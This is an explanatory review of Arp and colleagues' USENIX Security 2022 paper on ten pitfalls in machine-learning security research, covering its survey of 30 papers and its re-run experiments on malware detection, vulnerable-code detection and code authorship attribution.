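# "Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" (Arp et al., USENIX Security 2022)

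## What are the ten pitfalls, and why do they matter in security?

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022) describes ten common mistakes in how security researchers build and test systems that learn from data, such as malware detectors and network intrusion detectors. The paper calls these mistakes pitfalls and numbers them P1 to P10. Any of them can make a system look better than it is or lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about why it works.

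The eight authors are Daniel Arp of Technische Universität Berlin; Erwin Quiring, Alexander Warnecke and Konrad Rieck of Technische Universität Braunschweig; Feargus Pendlebury of King's College London, Royal Holloway and the Alan Turing Institute; Fabio Pierazzi of King's College London; Christian Wressnegger of the KASTEL Security Research Labs and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology; and Lorenzo Cavallaro of University College London. They posted a preprint in October 2020 and a revised version in November 2021. In August 2022 they presented the paper in Boston at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading academic conferences on computer security, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. They drew up the list of pitfalls, looked for them in 30 published papers, and re-ran experiments in four areas of security.

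### Training and scoring a classifier

Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as malicious and harmless apps. To build one, researchers collect examples, label each one, and turn it into a list of measurable properties, called features. For an app, these might be the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code. A learning algorithm adjusts the model to fit the labels on one part of the data, the training set. The researchers hold back the rest, the test set, and run the finished model on it.

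A model's test score estimates how well it will do on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the test set resembles those cases and was not used to build the model. Several of the pitfalls violate one of these conditions.

Many classifiers output a number, and the designer picks a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Every verdict then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, attacks flagged), false negatives (FN, attacks missed), false positives (FP, harmless cases flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless cases passed). The usual performance measures combine the number of cases in each group.

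| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | share of all verdicts that are right |
| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attacks that the detector catches |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are real attacks |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

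A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, but recall and the false positive rate don't, because each is calculated from only one class.

### Collecting and labelling data

Sampling bias (P1) means that the collected data does not represent the data the system will process in practice. Security researchers can rarely draw a random sample of attacks, so they combine whatever sources they have. If a dataset's harmless apps come mostly from Google's store and its malware mostly from Chinese app markets, a classifier can score well by telling the markets apart. Intrusion detection datasets often contain synthetic attacks, at a much higher frequency than attacks occur in real networks.

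Arp and colleagues do not expect researchers to remove this bias entirely. They recommend building several estimates of the real distribution and testing on each (one dataset per app market, for instance), not mixing incompatible sources, and stating what the data leaves out. The data shortage behind this problem persists. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025) covers 35 papers that developed a security classifier, and in 20 of them the researchers reported that limited or biased training data had hurt the classifier's performance.

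Label inaccuracy (P2) occurs when labels are wrong, unstable or uncertain. Nobody has a definitive list of malicious apps, so researchers commonly use VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many antivirus scanners, and count how many flag it as malicious. That count can change over time, and researchers choose for themselves how many detections make a file count as malicious. To reduce label errors and their effects, they can check a random sample by hand, use learning methods that tolerate noise, clean the training labels, and wait for labels to stabilize. Doubtful cases should stay in the test set, because a deployed system will encounter them too.

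To show that cleaning can work, Arp and colleagues randomly flipped 9.7% of the training labels in DREBIN, a standard set of Android apps. The precision of a classifier trained on these labels fell from 0.90 to 0.34. An existing cleaning method found 84% of the flipped labels and brought precision back to 0.89, but lowered recall somewhat. The reported F1 scores are 0.955 with the original labels, 0.727 after flipping and 0.933 after cleaning, whereas the precision and recall figures imply about 0.91, 0.50 and 0.87 for malware alone. The reported scores look like averages over the malware class and the much easier harmless class, so the initial drop and the gap left after cleaning were both somewhat larger than these scores suggest.

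### Designing and training the system

Data snooping (P3) happens when a model benefits from information that would not be available in practice. Arp and colleagues divide it into three types.

Test snooping is any use of the test set before the final evaluation. A common case involves tf-idf, which gives a word, code token or system call more weight the rarer it is across a collection. If a researcher computes these weights over all the data before splitting it into training and test sets, the training features reflect which tokens occur in the test samples. In deployment, no such information about future malware is available. Choosing features on the complete dataset leaks information in the same way.

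Temporal snooping means ignoring the order of events. If a researcher randomly splits three years of apps into training and test sets, the model trains on some apps from the third year and is tested on some from the first. It may therefore train on a late variant of a malware family before being tested on an early one. Old benchmarks cause a subtler form of the problem because researchers designing a new method have already read which techniques worked on them.

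Selective snooping means cleaning the data using information that a deployed system would not have, for example by dropping every app on which the virus scanners disagree. Three of the paper's eight authors, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Cavallaro, had done something similar in a 2019 study of Android malware with two colleagues. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the apps in between, about 13% of their source collection.

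The main protection is to set the test data aside early, splitting by date where time matters, and not use it until the final evaluation. Results on a well-known benchmark also need a companion experiment on recent data.

Even without data leakage, a model can learn spurious correlations (P4), which are patterns that separate the classes but have nothing to do with the security problem. The 2020 preprint called this pitfall "false causality". If most attacks in a dataset come from one part of the network, the model may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of attack behaviour. *Taking the Red Pill*, a short 2023 magazine version of the paper, follows a fictional company that sells a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. After customers complain, the engineers discover that the network gives the most weight to brackets and commas.

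They discover it with an explanation method, which traces a prediction back to the features behind it. The paper recommends this remedy. The explanation shows what the model relies on, but a person still has to judge whether that is legitimate. The same correlation can be a valid signal in one application and an artefact in another, so researchers should write down beforehand what the system is meant to detect.

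Biased parameter selection (P5) occurs when settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the size of a network or the alarm threshold, are chosen using the test data. If a researcher scores fifty combinations on the test set and publishes the best one, the result is partly luck. Choosing an intrusion detector's threshold from a ROC curve drawn from the test data has the same flaw, and the operator may be unable to reproduce that balance of detections and false alarms in real traffic.

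P5 is a special case of data snooping (P3). In a typical P3 case, the model learns from data or features containing information that should be unavailable during training. In P5, the training itself may be sound, but the test data influences which finished model is chosen. The distinction is not sharp, since the paper's appendix also lists tuning on the test data as a form of test snooping. P5 deserves a separate entry mostly because it is easier to prevent. Data snooping in general is hard to rule out because researchers can't unlearn what they know about a famous benchmark, but P5 can be prevented by using a third portion of the data, a validation set, only for tuning.

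### Measuring performance

A study has an inappropriate baseline (P6) when it compares its method with too narrow a range of alternatives, or with none. Researchers who test a new neural network only against other neural networks cannot tell whether the task needs one. A more complex model takes more resources to run and gives an attacker more to target. Arp and colleagues advise including simple models in the comparison, using automated tools to find a good standard model, and checking non-learning methods. In two of the four experiments they re-ran, a simple method beat a published neural network.

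Inappropriate performance measures (P7) hide what a user needs to know. With 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless cases, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. ROC curves are more informative but can still make a detector look better than it is when attacks are rare, because a false positive rate that looks tiny on the plot may mean many false alarms. The paper recommends measures that matter in daily operation, which for rare attacks usually means precision and recall. It doesn't give a universal list of correct measures.

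The problem persists in newer kinds of defence. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published systems related to attacks in which hostile text hijacks a language model. Three of the systems have a usable false positive rate, two have none, and the sixth has figures only for its attack software.

Researchers who avoid P7 by choosing suitable metrics can still misinterpret them through the base rate fallacy (P8). They may report recall and the false positive rate correctly but overrate the detector because they forget how few of the cases are attacks. For example, suppose a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate receives 100 attacks along with varying amounts of harmless activity.

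| Harmless cases | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 100 | about 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |

The detector and its ROC curve are the same in every row. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of attacks among all cases), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*).

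When attacks are rare and recall is high, half of all alarms are false when the false positive rate roughly equals the base rate. For half of its alarms to be real, this detector could raise only 99 false alarms in a million harmless cases. That is a rate of about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than its current 1%.

The calculation goes back to Stefan Axelsson, then at Ericsson, who published it in full in 2000. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and by then, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He based his assumption about what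 operators will tolerate on studies of industrial plants, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security, but the arithmetic does not depend on that assumption.

Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall when attacks are rare, and discussing false alarms in relation to the volume of harmless activity. The first row of the table shows why precision alone is not enough. Precision is 99% on a test set of half attacks and half harmless cases, and a reader who does not know about this equal split will expect the same precision in practice.

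### Deployment

Lab-only evaluation (P9) means testing a system only under laboratory conditions, without discussing what would change in practice. In website fingerprinting, for example, an attacker watches encrypted traffic and tries to guess which site a person is visiting. Many experiments assume that the person only visits sites from a fixed list, although real users can visit billions of pages. Researchers should keep data in chronological order, measure running time and storage, and deploy the system if possible. If ethical or privacy concerns rule out deployment, the best alternative is a simulation with openly stated limits.

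The final pitfall, an inappropriate threat model (P10), is the failure to consider attacks on the learning system itself. An attacker may poison the training data, copy the model by querying it, or craft an input that it misclassifies. Crafting such an input can be easy with PDF files, because the attacker can change the features without changing the visible document by adding content that an ordinary PDF reader ignores but the malware detector examines. Arp and colleagues ask researchers to define precisely what the attacker knows and can do, to assume that the attacker adapts to the defence, and, where possible, to test against an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

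### Is the list new?

A reader trained in statistics will recognise most of these pitfalls. Introductory courses teach students to keep test data separate, and Arp and colleagues cite a machine-learning textbook for sampling bias and data snooping. They acknowledge that some of the pitfalls "may seem obvious at first glance". Security researchers, beginning with Axelsson, had also been warning their own field for two decades.

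In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why intrusion detectors based on machine learning were so rare in real networks despite extensive research. Their answers included the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic, and a "semantic gap" between detecting unusual activity and telling the operator whether it is an attack.

Two years later Paxson also co-wrote *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* with Rossow, Dietrich and others. They had become interested in the subject because their own detectors worked in the laboratory but could do much worse outside it. The paper checked 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 against guidelines on correctness, transparency, realism and safety. For eight of those papers, it mattered whether the training and test sets contained the same malware families, but none of the eight discussed this.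 The typical paper tested its method on eight families.

The closest predecessor is *TESSERACT*, a 2019 study by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues. They took 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware, and tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. (DREBIN is also the name of the dataset.) When the training and test sets mixed apps from different years, the F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The share of malware also mattered. With the years mixed and 90% malware in both training and test sets, MaMaDroid reached 0.97. Pendlebury and colleagues distinguished this problem from the one Axelsson had described, in which sound measurements are easily misread. They argued that a flawed experiment gives misleading results whichever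 measure one reports.

The objection is largely right about the individual pitfalls, but Arp and colleagues claim only to be the first to examine such pitfalls systematically across security as a whole. Earlier critics had each covered one area or one type of error. The claim seems fair, and the broader scope is useful because someone working on source code has little reason to read a critique of intrusion detection. The guides still complement each other, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading both the ten pitfalls and the guidelines of Rossow and colleagues before designing an experiment. Even if the rules seem obvious, not all competent researchers know and follow them, since each of the 30 papers in the survey had at least three of the pitfalls.

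The pitfalls also tend to do more harm in security than in most other applications, because attackers look for mistakes to exploit. A model that relies on a spurious correlation does badly when conditions change, and an attacker can change them on purpose. If a malware detector has really learned to recognise app markets, for example, a criminal can get past it by uploading the same program somewhere else. Average performance on a test set is a poor guide to this risk, because attackers repeat whatever works instead of picking inputs at random.

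Security data would shift even if nobody attacked the model, because new malware families appear and ordinary software changes. A random split of the data therefore approximates deployment less well than it does for photographs of animals, and the shift limits how long even a sound result stays valid. Regular retraining is the natural response, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports experiments in which retrained classifiers still did not always perform consistently over time.

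The problem of rare events is less specific to security. Axelsson explained the base rate fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He thought the problem's growth over time was peculiar to computers. Faster machines produce more log data, he argued, and intrusions were unlikely to multiply at the same rate, so the false positive rate that a useful detector needs would keep getting harder to reach.

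## How common were the pitfalls in leading security papers?

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers for the pitfalls. The papers came from the four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS. They appeared between 2011 and 2020, with an emphasis on the later years, and all apply machine learning to a security task. The team excluded research on attacks against machine learning itself.

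Six of the papers deal with malware detection. There are four each on network intrusion detection, vulnerability discovery and website fingerprinting, and three each on social network abuse and the analysis of compiled programs. Two are about identifying who wrote a piece of code. The last four cover hidden messages (steganography), online scams, game bots and ad blocking. Members of the team co-wrote two of the malware papers, the 2014 paper that introduced DREBIN and the 2019 *TESSERACT* study.

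### How the reviewers graded the papers

Six researchers graded the papers. All had published on machine learning and security at one or more of the same conferences. Two of them independently read each paper and any code and data that came with it, without asking its authors for more information. They then discussed the paper with a third reviewer present, who could settle disputes.

The reviewers graded a pitfall as *present* if it affected the experiments and the researchers had done nothing to remedy it, and as *partly present* if they had reduced its effect without removing it. They added *discussed* to either grade if the paper acknowledged the problem. A pitfall was *not present* if it did not occur, or if the researchers had corrected the bias or narrowed their claims to allow for it. It was *unclear from text* if the paper gave too little information to rule it out. For threat models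 (P10), the reviewers could also choose *does not apply*.

When reviewers were in doubt, they gave the paper under review the benefit of the doubt. If two reviewers could not agree whether a pitfall was *present* or *partly present*, for example, they recorded *partly present*. The reviewers also met regularly and twice revised the definitions of the pitfalls as they read. After each revision, the original reviewers rechecked all the reviews they had finished.

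Before settling their disputes, the reviewers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832. This statistic measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected if the raters had handed out the same grades at random. The correction matters because two careless raters who ticked "present" for nearly everything would agree most of the time. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these reviewers disagreed about a sixth as much as chance would predict. By convention, values above 0.8 count as reliable.

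### What they found

Sampling bias (P1) was at least partly present in 27 of the 30 papers (90%), and data snooping (P3) in 22 (73%). Inappropriate threat models (P10), lab-only evaluations (P9) and inappropriate performance measures (P7) each affected more than half of the papers. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The counts for all ten pitfalls in Arp and colleagues' 2022 conference slides add up to 148 instances, or about five per paper.

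*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shortened version of the paper, gives a lower "present" share for each pitfall, counting only the papers in which the pitfall was fully present and the authors did not acknowledge it.

| Pitfall | Present and not discussed | At least partly present | Unclear from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Sampling bias | 60% | 90% | 0 papers |
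| P2 Label inaccuracy | 10% | 40% | 1 |
| P3 Data snooping | 57% | 73% | 4 |
| P4 Spurious correlations | 20% | 23% | 2 |
| P5 Biased parameter selection | 10% | 17% | 16 |
| P6 Inappropriate baseline | 20% | 27% | 1 |
| P7 Inappropriate performance measures | 33% | 53% | 0 |
| P8 Base rate fallacy | 10% | 40% | 2 |
| P9 Lab-only evaluation | 47% | 63% | 0 |
| P10 Inappropriate threat model | 17% | 67% | 0 |

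The gap is widest for threat models, where the 2024 share is 17% but two thirds of the papers had some trouble. The 2024 share omits 11 papers in which the researchers acknowledged the pitfall but did not remedy it.

The reviewers found biased parameter selection in 17% of the papers, the lowest share for any pitfall, but the true share may be higher. In another 16 papers, they could not tell how the researchers had chosen their settings, usually because the text did not describe the tuning. If all 16 had tuned on the test data, the share would be 70%. The figure for spurious correlations is probably too low, since a reader can rarely spot one without examining the trained model.

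The papers discuss only 33 of the 148 instances (22%). Arp and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers were unaware of the problems, though they grant that some may have left the discussion out deliberately. Fourteen of the discussed instances concern threat models, six sampling bias, six label inaccuracy, and none data snooping. This breakdown gives some support to the view that researchers were unaware, because those who notice a leak between training and test data can usually fix it and rerun the experiment, so the leaks that remain in published papers are mostly ones that nobody noticed.

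The number of pitfalls in a paper is a poor measure of its worth. Every paper in the sample has at least three, so *TESSERACT* must too, even though its purpose was to expose flawed experiments. Arp and colleagues say that all 30 papers make excellent contributions, and they told their conference audience that they find pitfalls in their own work too.

### What the papers' authors thought

The team also surveyed the researchers whose papers it had reviewed. It contacted the 135 whose details it had, and 49 (36%) replied, who had worked on 13 of the 30 papers between them. For each pitfall, they rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that it might affect their own paper, that it is frequent in security papers, and that it is easy to avoid in most cases.

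The response was generally positive. Of the 49 respondents, 46 had read the paper and 48 agreed that it helps to raise awareness, including at least two who had not read it. All of them accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, and the average was 2.77 possible pitfalls per paper, with a standard deviation of 1.53.

The authors and reviewers agreed less on whether particular pitfalls affected particular papers. Their average agreement was 63%. Reviewers found an average of 4.9 of the ten pitfalls per paper across all 30 papers, while authors admitted an average of 2.77. If the 13 papers were typical of the sample, random verdicts at those rates would agree about half the time. This estimate is rough because the scale also allowed neutral answers, but it indicates that, after allowing for chance, the authors agreed with the reviewers far less than the reviewers agreed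 with one another.

The surveyed authors may have been defensive, or they may have known details of their experiments that their papers left out. Arp and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that researchers do not yet share an understanding of what the pitfalls mean. As an example, they cite the 44% of respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

| Pitfall | Frequent in security papers | Easy to avoid |
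|---|---|---|
| P9 Lab-only evaluation | 92% | – |
| P8 Base rate fallacy | 77% | 46% |
| P7 Inappropriate performance measures | 69% | 62% |
| P1 Sampling bias | 69% | – |
| P5 Biased parameter selection | – | 62% |

These are the pitfalls that stood out in the answers, and a dash means that Arp and colleagues do not single out the pitfall on that question. Data snooping is missing from the "frequent" column, although the reviewers found it more often than any other pitfall except sampling bias. Inappropriate performance measures are in both columns. Most respondents consider this pitfall easy to avoid, but the reviewers found it in 16 papers, about half the sample.

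The percentages are probably shares of 13 papers rather than of the 49 respondents. The five values in the table match 12, 10, 9, 8 and 6 out of 13 after rounding, and the average of 2.77 is 36 divided by 13. With 49 respondents, no whole number of people gives 77%, 62% or 46%, and no whole number of admitted pitfalls gives an average of 2.77. This inference is not certain, because respondents could skip questions and the 44% for data snooping does not fit a total of 13. If it is right, one paper changes each result by almost eight percentage points, which is the entire difference between 77% and 69%.

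The respondents were also self-selected. Authors who welcomed the criticism may have been more likely to answer, and nobody answered for 17 of the papers. Arp and colleagues anonymised the responses to encourage frankness, which helps but cannot make up for missing replies. The admissions deserve more weight than the praise, since researchers have little to gain from criticising their own published work.

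### How far the counts can be trusted

Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples that cover many topics and apply machine learning successfully, rather than drawing them at random. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, searched the same four conferences for every paper that trains a model and reports its performance, and found 744 from 2013 to 2022. Their period and criteria were somewhat different, but on any similar count the 30 papers are only a few per cent of the total.

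Hand-picking the papers could have made the pitfalls look less or more common than they are. Successful papers at selective conferences are probably more careful than average work, but researchers who already had certain mistakes in mind may have thought first of papers that contain them.

Even if the 30 papers were a random sample, the estimates would be imprecise. Data snooping was found in 22 papers, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 88% for the true share. Inappropriate performance measures were found in 16, which would give an interval of about 34% to 72%. The survey is therefore good evidence that sampling bias and data snooping were common, but weak evidence for any exact percentage or for the order of the pitfalls in the middle of the table.

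A second weakness is that the reviewers refined their criteria while reading the same papers they were judging. Arp and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it fitted the definitions to problems that really occur, but it also means that the study never tested the final definitions on new papers. The alpha of 0.832 doesn't address this, since it only measures how closely members of one team, who met regularly, agreed in their grading. Outsiders might judge the same papers differently. Settling doubts in each paper's favour prevents some overcounting, but not the overcounting caused by a definition that is too broad.

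The 2020 preprint listed inappropriate baselines (P6) among the pitfalls affecting more than half of the papers, but the published version lists performance measures (P7) instead. In the final counts, inappropriate baselines affected 27% of the papers. Either the team changed many grades or the preprint named the wrong pitfall. Both versions report the same main findings on sampling bias, data snooping and the minimum of three pitfalls per paper.

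Some pitfalls, such as sampling bias and lab-only evaluation, are partly outside a researcher's control. In the 2023 magazine version, Arp and colleagues advise researchers to mitigate what they can and openly acknowledge the rest. The grading only partly matches this advice, because a paper that narrowed its claims counted as free of the pitfall, but one that only acknowledged the problem still counted as affected.

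For sampling bias, the 2024 share of 60% is therefore a fairer basis for criticism than the headline 90%, because in those 18 papers the researchers neither reduced the bias nor mentioned it, even though they could always have mentioned it.

Data snooping, fully present in 17 papers, is harder to excuse because researchers can prevent most forms of it. The category is broad, though, and its forms can distort results by very different amounts. The grades show whether researchers dealt with a pitfall, not how much it changed their results.

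## How much did the pitfalls change results?

Arp and colleagues re-ran experiments in four areas and measured effects ranging from a few percentage points to about half of a system's accuracy. Most of the experiments involve several pitfalls at once, so they rarely isolate the effect of one pitfall.

### Malware detection

Many Android studies draw on AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. Researchers who sort these apps by scanner verdict alone therefore separate them largely by market. The older DREBIN dataset seems to have a similar skew. Google Play supplied 76.2% of its harmless apps and only 4.6% of its malware, although the origin of most of that malware is unknown.

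To measure the effect, the team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One also included 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, and the other included 1,000 from Google Play. The team trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, once with DREBIN's features and once with those of OPSEQS, a detector that uses short sequences of program instructions. A linear support vector machine is a simple model that gives every feature a weight and adds the weights up. The results are averages over ten runs.

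| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

DREBIN's accuracy barely changed, but its recall fell by almost 12 percentage points (the paper reports the relative drop, 12.2%). It missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps in the dataset with Chinese malware and 154 of every 1,000 in the one with Google Play malware. Accuracy does not reflect most of this drop because ten elevenths of the apps are harmless.

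In the dataset with Chinese malware, the address "play.google.com" was one of the five features that weighed most towards classifying an app as harmless. This suggests that DREBIN was partly classifying apps by the store they came from. That can't fully explain the drop, because OPSEQS doesn't use web addresses and its recall fell even further. Other differences between the markets may have revealed the origin, and Google Play malware may also be harder to detect because it has already passed Google's vetting. The experiment changes the malware and removes the shortcut together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop each change caused. Still, the 0.964 would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to protect Google Play users. Even 0.846 is probably too high, because the experiment deliberately ignored the age of the apps when splitting the data.

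The choice of measure also hides damage in the paper's test of label errors, in which the team flipped and then cleaned some of DREBIN's training labels. The printed F1 scores look like averages over both classes, and the precision of 0.34 after flipping supports this reading. Even with perfect recall, it would limit the F1 score for malware to

2 × 0.34 × 1 / (0.34 + 1) ≈ 0.51.

The printed score is 0.727. If the printed figures are plain averages of the two classes' F1 scores, the score for harmless apps must be twice the printed figure minus the malware score:

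| Training labels | Printed F1 | F1 for malware | Implied F1 for harmless apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.955 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 9.7% flipped | 0.727 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Flipped, then cleaned | 0.933 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The printed scores are very likely averages over both classes, because the implied scores are what one would expect if harmless apps far outnumber malware. By the printed scores, label errors reduce the classifier's performance by 24%, but for malware alone the reduction is about 45%. An analyst would notice an even bigger change in false alarms, from one for every nine real detections to almost two for every one. Averaging over both classes is legitimate, but readers need to know about it, particularly since the F1 scores in the paper's app-market experiment are for malware alone.

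Randomly flipping labels is also a poor approximation of real label errors, which probably cluster among apps that are hard to judge. A cleaning method that finds 84% of random errors may find a smaller share of real ones.

Later work suggests that malware classifiers outside Android also commonly learn shortcuts, and that these are hard to remove. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examines classifiers that analyse a program's file without running it, and finds that they relied mainly on compiler traces, signs of compression, certificate details and embedded text. When the researchers changed the dataset's make-up to weaken these correlations, the model switched to other artefacts instead of learning what the programs do. If that holds generally, balancing the sources of apps, as Arp and colleagues recommend, is worth doing but won't by itself produce a detector that recognises malicious behaviour.

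*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza et al., 2025) estimates how much two neural networks, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on spurious correlations. Both networks read the raw bytes of Windows programs. The study used an explanation method to divide the relevance for each verdict among the parts of the file. One part is slack bytes, the padding that the compiler leaves between sections, which should not affect the verdict. On harmless programs, slack bytes received 26% of the relevance in MalConv and 41% in BBDNN, while the actual code received 54% and 48%. On malware, slack bytes received only 9% and 11%.

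Perasso and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and it covers just 420 files. All the harmless files come from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, so the differences between harmless and malicious files may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its software, which would itself be sampling bias. The study also measures what the networks respond to, but not how many detections they would lose without the padding.

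### Finding vulnerable code

VulDeePecker is a neural network that reads short pieces of source code and predicts whether they contain a vulnerability. Arp and colleagues tested it on its designers' own data, using 39,757 snippets related to memory buffers, of which 26% are labelled vulnerable. They first looked for artefacts by hand and found that some buffer sizes occur almost only in harmless snippets. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in harmless code.

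This is weaker evidence than it looks. The three sizes with a strong skew account for only 242 buffers. By far the most common size that Arp and colleagues list, 100, occurs 6,364 times, and 68% of those cases are in harmless code, close to the 74% of all snippets that are harmless. VulDeePecker also replaces every number with a generic placeholder before passing the code to the network. Arp and colleagues point out that buffer sizes can't be determined after this step, so the network can hardly be using them directly.

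They make that point in a separate criticism about labels. Whether a buffer overflows depends on its size and on the length of what the program writes into it. VulDeePecker removes the numbers and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens (words and symbols of code), so both pieces of information can be lost. For some snippets, neither a person nor a model could then work out the label from the remaining code.

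The team next used an explanation method to find the ten most influential tokens in each snippet. Number placeholders, brackets and commas often appeared among them, although they are common in both classes. Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because ten tokens make up at least a fifth of each snippet and brackets are common in code. The team also concedes that the explanations are hard to interpret.

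The comparison with simpler models is more convincing. The team trained a linear support vector machine on overlapping runs of up to three tokens, and built another classifier with AutoSklearn, a tool that searches for a good combination of standard models. They measured recall at a false positive rate of 2.9%.

| Model | Parameters | Area under ROC curve | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
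| Linear support vector machine | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

The linear model is 18 times smaller than VulDeePecker and misses 37 of every 1,000 vulnerable snippets, compared with 182 for VulDeePecker. Their areas under the curve are almost the same, so a paper that reported only those would not have shown this fivefold difference.

The linear model uses only short fragments of each snippet and ignores their order, so its success shows that a model can do well on this dataset without representing how a program works. But the linear model may just be better at exploiting the same artefacts, so this result doesn't show that it can find vulnerabilities in real software.

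*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) extends the argument to the most widely used datasets of single functions. A standard classifier that ignored the structure of the code could score highly on them after half an hour of training and testing on a laptop. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove leading detectors get their scores the same way. It also argues that for most functions, nobody can tell whether they are vulnerable without seeing the surrounding program. This is the same label problem as in VulDeePecker, on a larger scale.

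Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*. They edited code samples and measured how five neural detectors responded. Edits that kept the features of a vulnerability changed only about 2% of verdicts, as they should. But when Das and colleagues removed those features, the detectors still called the code vulnerable about 84% of the time. Edits involving spurious features lowered recall by up to 29% in detectors that represent code as a graph. A detector that still flags code after someone has fixed the bug is presumably responding to something else in the code, and would be of little use to a developer.

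### Identifying who wrote a program

Researchers who try to identify programmers by their coding style often use entries from Google Code Jam, a programming competition. All contestants solve the same problems, so a classifier can't tell them apart by the task. But contestants are in a hurry, and most paste a personal template into every entry whether they need it or not. One contestant's files all contain the same two lists of numbers, which the programs never use.

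Arp and colleagues tested two published methods for identifying who wrote a program: Caliskan and colleagues' method, and a simplified version of Abuhamad and colleagues' method with comparable accuracy. They used 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers, each of whom had solved the same eight problems. They trained on seven problems and tested on the eighth, rotating through all eight. When they used a tool they had written to delete unused code from only the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also cleaned the training files and retrained, accuracy was 7% below the original level for Caliskan's method and 6% below it for Abuhamad's.

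The paper doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and the bars in its chart carry no values. An earlier study narrows the range. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, tested both methods on a dataset of the same size from the same competition, and got 90% for Caliskan's and 88% for Abuhamad's. (Quiring and Rieck are also on the team behind the ten pitfalls.) If the new experiment started from the same level, the two readings give the following accuracies:

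| Method | Original | Test files cleaned: points / relative | Retrained: points / relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | 90% | 42% / 47% | 83% / 84% |
| Abuhamad and colleagues | 88% | 40% / 46% | 82% / 83% |

The relative reading is somewhat more likely. The paper's malware table uses relative changes, and in the version of the chart that Arp and colleagues reprinted in 2024, the vertical axis labels start at 40%, so a bar at 40% would have almost no height. The conclusion is much the same under either reading.

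The 48% drop shows how much the trained classifiers depended on templates, and so what might happen if someone applied them to code without any. The 6 to 7% drop is the better estimate of how much the templates had inflated the published accuracy, since the methods could still tell programmers apart after retraining on code without templates. Arp and colleagues call this result encouraging.

Results are less encouraging on code from outside the competition. Gong and Zhong (2026), in *How challenging it is to identify real code authors*, collected 14,467 commits (recorded changes) by 221 authors from five long-running Apache software projects. They tested a later neural method from Abuhamad and colleagues. Accuracy fell by 43% on average when they trained it on older code and tested it on newer code, and by 62% when they trained it on one project and tested it on another. Updating or adapting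 the model recovered part of the loss.

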